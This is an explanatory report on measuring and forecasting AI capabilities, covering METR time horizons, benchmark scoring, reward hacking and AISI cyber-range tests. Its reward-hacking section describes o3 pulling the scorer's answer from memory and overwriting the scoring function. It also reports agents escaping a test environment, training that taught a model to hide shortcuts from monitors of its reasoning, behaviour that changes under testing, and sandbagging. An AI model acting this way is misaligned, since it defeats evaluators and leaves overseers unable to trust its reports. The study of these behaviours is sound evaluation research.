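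How the evaluator combines those runs can matter a great deal. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Assume that it had an even chance in each run on the mixed tasks. The same set of runs then gives three different scores:

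| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All six runs must succeed | 34% |
| Average over the runs | 50% |
| One success in six is enough | 66% |

The last rule is fair only if users can also tell which of six answers is right. A programmer with good tests might be able to, but someone asking for legal advice probably could not.

The choice of scaffold does not always affect the score. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised METR for not testing agents with Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own programming tools. According to a correction to the post, METR had tried both and found no difference. But in its 2025 comparison with human review, METR warned that it had used a basic scaffold and that better tools or a larger budget could have given much better results. A published score should come with the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget, so readers can tell whether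 two scores are comparable.

### Whether the model exploited the scorer

A model can also get a high score by interfering with the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking, because models seem to learn it during training that rewards high scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. When METR asked it to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the program appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

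In HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks, o3 did something of this kind in 0.7 percent of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the behavior was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30 percent of runs, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggested that o3 could get around the scoring function more easily in RE-Bench because it could see the whole function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

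Asking the model to solve the task as intended made little difference to how often it cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces METR's figures for one task. The model cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, and in 95 percent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had likely intended. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the difference between 16 and 19 could easily be due to chance. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

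METR looked for cheating in two ways. It inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and it had another model read the transcripts and flag likely cases for people to review. To compare the methods, it applied both to runs by an older model. The transcript reader found four cases and the inspection of high scores found three. Two were the same, so together they found five. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3/2, or six, so they probably missed about one. They may well have missed more, because a well-hidden case would be hard for either method to find. METR leaves the successful cheating it finds out of its reported results, but any it missed would still be included.

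Newer models still cheat. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI models in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

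If the test has about 125 runs per model, 0.8 percent is a single run, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 4.4 percent. Chance could therefore explain the difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not the difference between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Like other benchmark scores, a cheating rate depends on the tasks and the scorer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the two Anthropic models on a different set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, though they had tied in Gray Swan's test. In some of the runs flagged as cheating, the numbers in Fable's code differed from the ones it had described. At first, peralice thought the grader had flagged these runs wrongly, because Fable's account of its work sounded honest. The findings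 come from a couple of days' work and are tentative, but they show why an auditor should read the code as well as the model's summary of it.

### Penalising the sign of a shortcut

Developers want to train this behaviour away, and the obvious method is to detect and penalise it. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach models to cheat in ways the detector can't pick up. In October 2026, Google published figures from a training run in which something similar happened.

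Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that plans a shortcut often says so there. In this run, the training acted directly on the written reasoning and penalised openly discussed shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the main results:

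| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but the solutions suggested that it had grown. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Use of the words fell much faster than the number of mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model also wrote less about each one.

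The model could lower its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the training rewarded both. Before the penalty, what the model wrote was a useful sign of shortcuts because training did not discourage it from mentioning them. After the penalty was added, its writing no longer reliably showed what it was doing. Safety drivers who know that the company is watching the disengagement rate can make that measure unreliable in the same way, by not taking over in borderline cases.

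In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. But the evidence still comes from small runs, and the "features associated with hacking" are themselves only a sign of shortcuts, though the penalty targeted them less directly.

A reward can distort behaviour even when nobody meant it to measure anything important. MIRI's review describes how OpenAI trained models using an automatic judge that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to train newer models, which learned to do the same.

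METR suggested using the detector to find the weakness in the scoring code and then repairing the code. This remedy does not reward concealment, because the shortcut no longer raises the model's score whether or not the model's output mentions it.

### Where AI tests have an advantage over road reports

An auditor can often repeat an AI test, which is impossible with a drive through San Francisco. When Google replayed its safety drivers' takeovers in simulation, it had to guess how other people on the road would have reacted. A programming test produces a patch, which anyone with a copy can judge again by a different standard. For the 2026 study, METR gave the maintainers stored patches from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, and did not run the models itself.

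Evaluators can also keep tasks private. METR runs openly available models only through providers that agree to store no data from its private tasks, so the answers are less likely to end up in training data. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. The faults in SWE-bench Verified are known in such detail partly because anyone can read its tasks. A private benchmark therefore needs an independent reviewer with full access.

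Outsiders can check a developer's results without seeing everything the developer has. In a 2025 trial, METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on the hidden reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had worked. California had no comparable way to check which takeovers a company had left out of its report.

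Somebody needs the time and access to use these advantages. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions said the environment was part of a benchmark.

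## Forecasting from AI capability trends

A forecast needs several years of scores on a scale that models do not max out. SWE-bench Verified stopped meeting this requirement once the best models had solved nearly all of its fair tasks. METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling, because it measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and someone can always write a longer task. The New York Times compared the time horizon's growth to Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

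### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

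METR times people who are new to the code they work on, so it describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. When p is 0.8, (t/h)^β is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

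METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent (reported by tdo, 2025, in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 a predicted success rate of 89 percent on ten-minute tasks and 26 percent on eight-hour tasks.

The 80 percent horizon is not a separate measurement, because two numbers determine the whole curve. METR (2026) pointed out in January that getting better at hard tasks can shorten a model's 80 percent horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

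The horizon is also not the time an AI agent spends working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR has published several doubling times since March 2025, and they cover different periods and tasks:

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
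| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The November figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year.

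Most of the difference between the doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months comes from the choice of period, rather than a sudden acceleration in 2026. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 6.5 months for the whole record and less than three months for the part since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly slower than the latter, though METR had changed the tasks again by November.

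Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the tasks METR used before January and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks were better but acknowledged that they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Apple's disengagement figures for 2018 had the same weakness to a much greater degree, because Apple changed its counting rule partway through.

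METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

METR also added open-ended tasks that a program cannot score, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did this less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results, citing MIT Technology Review.

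The weak results fit an earlier finding by Epoch AI that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers to such work automatically, so developers can train models on it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing. A trend measured on programming tasks may therefore be much faster than progress in work that is harder to check.

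### How firm the numbers are

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. It estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Wide error ranges make it difficult to forecast from time horizon estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every seven months, it takes more than two years to go from the low end of that interval to the high end.

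The human times are uncertain too, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals normally differ. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

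The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would occur if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The human times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

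Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, and those of older models by less.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so equal steps on METR's chart.

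This does not undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth, and their estimates for the strongest models barely differ from METR's. They also calculated an ability score for each model from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The chart is therefore good evidence of which models are more capable and how steadily ability has risen, but weaker evidence of what a model can do in a given number of hours. Nguyen and Fithian had no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way beyond that point.

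METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting levels. A reply published by Transformer objected that the tests behind those trends often share the same faults: guesses about how long tasks take humans, unrealistic tasks, and developers who tune their models to the test. If so, these trends add less confidence in METR's original result than independent measurements would.

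### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete long tasks 99 percent of the time has to use a formula, because METR does not measure this. The simplest formula assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, as the earlier Tesla calculation did.

That assumption can be tested against the two horizons METR does report. If the failure rate were constant, the 50 percent horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1, times the 80 percent horizon. The ratio was about five in METR's 2025 data and 5.5 for GPT-5. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 2.8.

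One explanation for a ratio of five is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Toby Ord, who proposed a constant failure rate in 2025, adopted this explanation in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this explanation, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In the earlier example of trips on easy and hard roads, the failure rate on each kind of road was constant, yet the 50 percent distance was about 34 miles and the 80 percent distance about 5, a ratio of nearly seven.

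No mixture of constant failure rates can bring the ratio below 3.1, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 2.8, if accurate, would require a failure rate that rises during a task. The horizon estimates are so uncertain that the 2.8 may also be noise.

Repeated runs contain more information than the curve. If chance alone decided whether an agent succeeded, the agent would often pass a task on one run and fail it on another. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result for 83 percent of model-task pairs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Much of the variation must therefore come from differences between tasks. According to Zhao, another analysis of METR's repeated runs accounted for those differences and found that failure became more likely as a task went on.

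Even that conclusion holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption in four experiments, using two openly available models on tasks made up of a series of steps. Each time, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the full task was twice as long. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, but they show how a long task can be harder from the first step.

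So we can't tell from the published horizons which of the two earlier estimates of the 99 percent reliability horizon is closer, 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon or about 1/200 of it.

### A projection from 16 to 160 hours

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the figure will reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A tenfold increase takes log2(10), or about 3.32, doublings. That would take about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

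| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon goes from 16 to 160 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| Added delay if the 16 hours was 2.3 times too high | 4 months | 8 months |
| Added delay for 80% success (ratio of 5) | 8 months | 16 months |
| Added delay for 99% success (ratio of 69 to 200) | 22 to 28 months | 43 to 54 months |

The date depends much more on the choice of doubling time and the required reliability than on errors in the human timings. Someone who needs 99 percent success would wait roughly three years even at the fast rate. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the first row is already partly out of date, because 40 hours is only two doublings short of 160.

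The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In METR's comparison, an exponential curve fit better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the comparison covered only models released up to March 2025.

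The rate could rise because AI now helps with AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the 12-month projection would shrink to six months. But METR's public time horizons do not yet show this acceleration, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is no faster than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR reported in January.

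Even an accurate projection would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and clearly specified. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to tasks that take people a working month and a working year. It labels the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products, and its error bands leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

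Past forecasts from this trend have underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to about seven hours by late 2026, but the reported figure is about 40. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in March that the guess already felt much too conservative.

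By contrast, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell far below their earlier trend. Neither history shows which way the AI trend will bend next, but both are good reasons to publish a range of dates instead of a single date.

### Whether driving is a good guide

People often cite self-driving cars when arguing against short AI timelines. The cars performed impressively in demonstrations years before they could carry the public, and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, expects AI agents to need the same "march of nines." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, has also stressed how long driverless cars struggled with unusual situations. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he wrote that only some of METR's graph made sense. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that people and organisations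 take a long time to turn a new capability into reliable, widespread use.

A forecaster can use the march of nines to work out how many doublings are needed, but must estimate separately how long each one takes. One nine would take five and a half years at the pace METR estimated for Tesla, but one year if the doubling time is 3.6 months. So even if Karpathy's description of the work is right, AI agents could finish it much sooner than cars did. This assumes that the software trend also holds at high reliability, which nobody has measured.

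Many kinds of digital work also require less reliability than driving. A safety-critical mistake in traffic causes harm within seconds, but a programmer can read an agent's code before anyone runs it. Suppose a task would take a person two hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the person redoes every failed task by hand, delegating takes 20 minutes plus half of two hours, or 80 minutes on average. That is 40 minutes less than doing every task by hand. In general, delegation saves time when the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time needed to do the task by hand, which is one in six here.

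Agents can also retry tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and retries would not have helped on the tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run. Retries also cost money. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

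The case for tolerating errors depends most on how easily they can be caught before they do harm. In much of programming, a test or a quick look reveals a failure, so the case is strong. It is weak when judging the result takes as long as producing it, or when a mistake takes effect at once, as when an agent makes a payment or deletes a file. Such work resembles driving more closely, and it includes many of the tasks on which the models did badly in METR's November update.

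Self-driving cars are a poor guide to how fast a finished AI model will spread. Waymo had to buy and equip every car and win approval for new kinds of service, and after more than five years of public driverless rides it has about 3,600 vehicles. An AI developer can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations take longer to adopt a model than to get access to it, because they must decide what to trust it with and rearrange their work around it. That can happen quickly in a small software team and take years in a hospital, so one analogy is unlikely to suit both.

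### Evidence from real work

The best way to test a capability trend is to see how AI performs in people's actual jobs. METR ran such a test in early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

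The slowdown is compatible with the time horizons because METR's benchmark compares AI with people who are new to a project. These developers knew their projects thoroughly, and they also spent time writing instructions for the AI and correcting its results. But anyone who relied on the developers' own impressions would have concluded that AI had sped up their work.

The trial is now too old for its results to apply to current tools. METR's follow-up, which it discussed in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others did not submit tasks they would have disliked doing without it. The experiment lost many of the cases in which AI probably helped most. Tesla's figures have a similar problem, because owners choose when to switch the system on.

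OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Those success rates are far below what the benchmark would predict. With METR's average slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90 percent of three-hour tasks. A 46 percent success rate implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, close to what METR first measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. By this rough comparison, performance in OpenAI's own research was more than a year behind performance on METR's tasks.

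The rates of improvement look much more similar. On the same curve, going from 23 to 46 percent in seven months means the horizon grew about 3.3 times, or doubled about every four months. This assumes that METR's slope applies to OpenAI's work and that researchers handed over similar tasks in both months. If so, METR's trend gave roughly the right pace of improvement but far too high a level.

Naam (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looked at 80 percent success. At that success rate, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That supports Karpathy's point, since the length of tasks agents complete half the time can grow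 faster than the length of tasks they complete reliably.

The exact ratios deserve less weight. Naam reconstructed the models' horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. According to Zhao, the 80 percent horizon also changes by about a factor of ten under Moss's method, which allows for differences between tasks of the same length. Finally, some tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible for anyone, whereas METR tries to remove such tasks from its collection.

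Companies can also make well-founded claims that sound more impressive than their average results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern," able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The claim can still be true, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task may fail many shorter ones. OpenAI added that people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

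The kind of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the complex code used to run finished models. If a test included only these two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 40 to 60 percent would raise the overall success rate from 47 to 57 percent without any change in the agents. A test car's disengagement rate improves in the same way when it drives more of its miles on the highway.

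## Judging danger from AI capability tests

The main worry with self-driving cars was numbers that overstated the technology, but in a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model can do more harm. For example, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. A research manager would have to plan around those failures, but a criminal using the same agents to break into companies would need only one attempt to succeed.

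### When one success is enough

A taxi ride is a long chain of decisions, and a single bad one can ruin it. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99 percent of the time and any failure spoils the whole, the chance of completing the task is:

0.99^100 = 0.37

An attacker can often start again after a failure. If each try has only a 5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is:

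1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

Both formulas assume that each step or try is independent of the others, but repeated attacks often aren't. Suppose a model can always break into one network in 20 but never into the others. Its average success rate is still 5 percent, but 50 tries against the same network are no better than one. Retrying therefore wouldn't help a spy who wants one ministry's files, but a ransomware gang that doesn't care which company it robs could try 50 different networks and would still have a 92 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

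A failed attempt can also spoil later ones, for example by alerting a security team that then fixes the weakness. But a model searching for flaws in software that the attacker has downloaded can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy with a stolen password but much harder with instructions for making a pathogen, because someone would have to test them in a laboratory.

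The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a string of failures. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time and a tester gives it 12 attempts, there is a 54 percent chance that all 12 will fail (0.95^12). The published score would then be zero, even though an attacker who made about 50 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 60 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

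### Which error costs more

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Test of usefulness | An unreliable product goes on sale too early | A useful product arrives late |
| Test of danger | The developer adds safeguards that nobody needed | A dangerous ability has no safeguards |

Needless safeguards cost money and annoy users whose harmless requests the model refuses. But the developer can remove those safeguards later, while nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records that missing safeguards allowed.

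A developer's incentives also differ between the two rows. High scores on programming benchmarks help sell a model, so engineers look hard for the tools and instructions that bring out its best work. Nobody has the same commercial reason to raise scores on a danger test, where a high score can delay a launch. A company could run both kinds of test honestly and still measure how useful the model is at its best while underestimating how dangerous it can be.

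### How a danger score comes out too low

The usual cause is weak elicitation, meaning the tester has not drawn out the model's best performance. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, small changes to the scaffold raised the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had access, whereas an attacker can keep improving the scaffold for months.

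A small computing budget has a similar effect. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that results were still improving when the tokens ran out. The score therefore measured what the model could do within that budget, and an attacker who paid for more tokens could expect better results.

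Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to change its behaviour when it recognised a test. A model that does this could in principle also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An automatic summary on PulseAugur lists test recognition among METR's concerns, because it could weaken assessments of the model's behaviour. One check for sandbagging is to train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a model that was hiding an ability should improve much faster than one that lacked it.

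Finally, outsiders usually test models that a company has released or is about to release, but the company may have stronger ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's public models could suggest steady progress with one jump in spring 2026, whereas its internal models showed that progress had sped up. Safeguards for customers don't cover unreleased models, which can still do damage inside the company or if they are stolen.

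### Britain's simulated networks, April to December 2026

AISI's tests show how quickly a danger score can go out of date. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported on a range called The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated a human expert would need 20 hours.

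Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its ability to attack the industrial part was not tested.

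A success rate of three in ten would be far too low for a taxi, but it would give an attacker a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. However, AISI said the ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

The results soon improved. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, so the gains were not limited to one developer. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones 3 times, but chance alone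 would produce a difference that large more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the newer version was better at that range. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is stronger evidence of improvement and left AISI with no unsolved range.

AISI had already begun building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

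| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

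An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The other figures for Zero Energy come from AISI and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

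The test was easier than an attack on a real company in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. This is the right way to measure the models' ability, since a determined user may get around the safeguards, but it does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

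The lack of defenders matters a great deal because a competent security team would have many chances to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours, and nothing in the range rewarded a model for avoiding detection. The head start also means the scores somewhat overstate how well the models would attack from the intended starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, this error can't explain why it failed every time while its successors never failed.

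That jump from no successes to nothing but successes probably exaggerates the change in ability. A range with a pass-or-fail result turns small gains on each step into a large gain overall. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 95 percent of the time will complete fewer than one attack in 100, while a model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete nine in ten. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company that tests AI models, found a large but less abrupt rise over the same generation. In its FrontierCyber tests, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

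| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is hard for a model. But unlike Zero Energy, the test still has an unsolved level.

### What the speed of change means for thresholds

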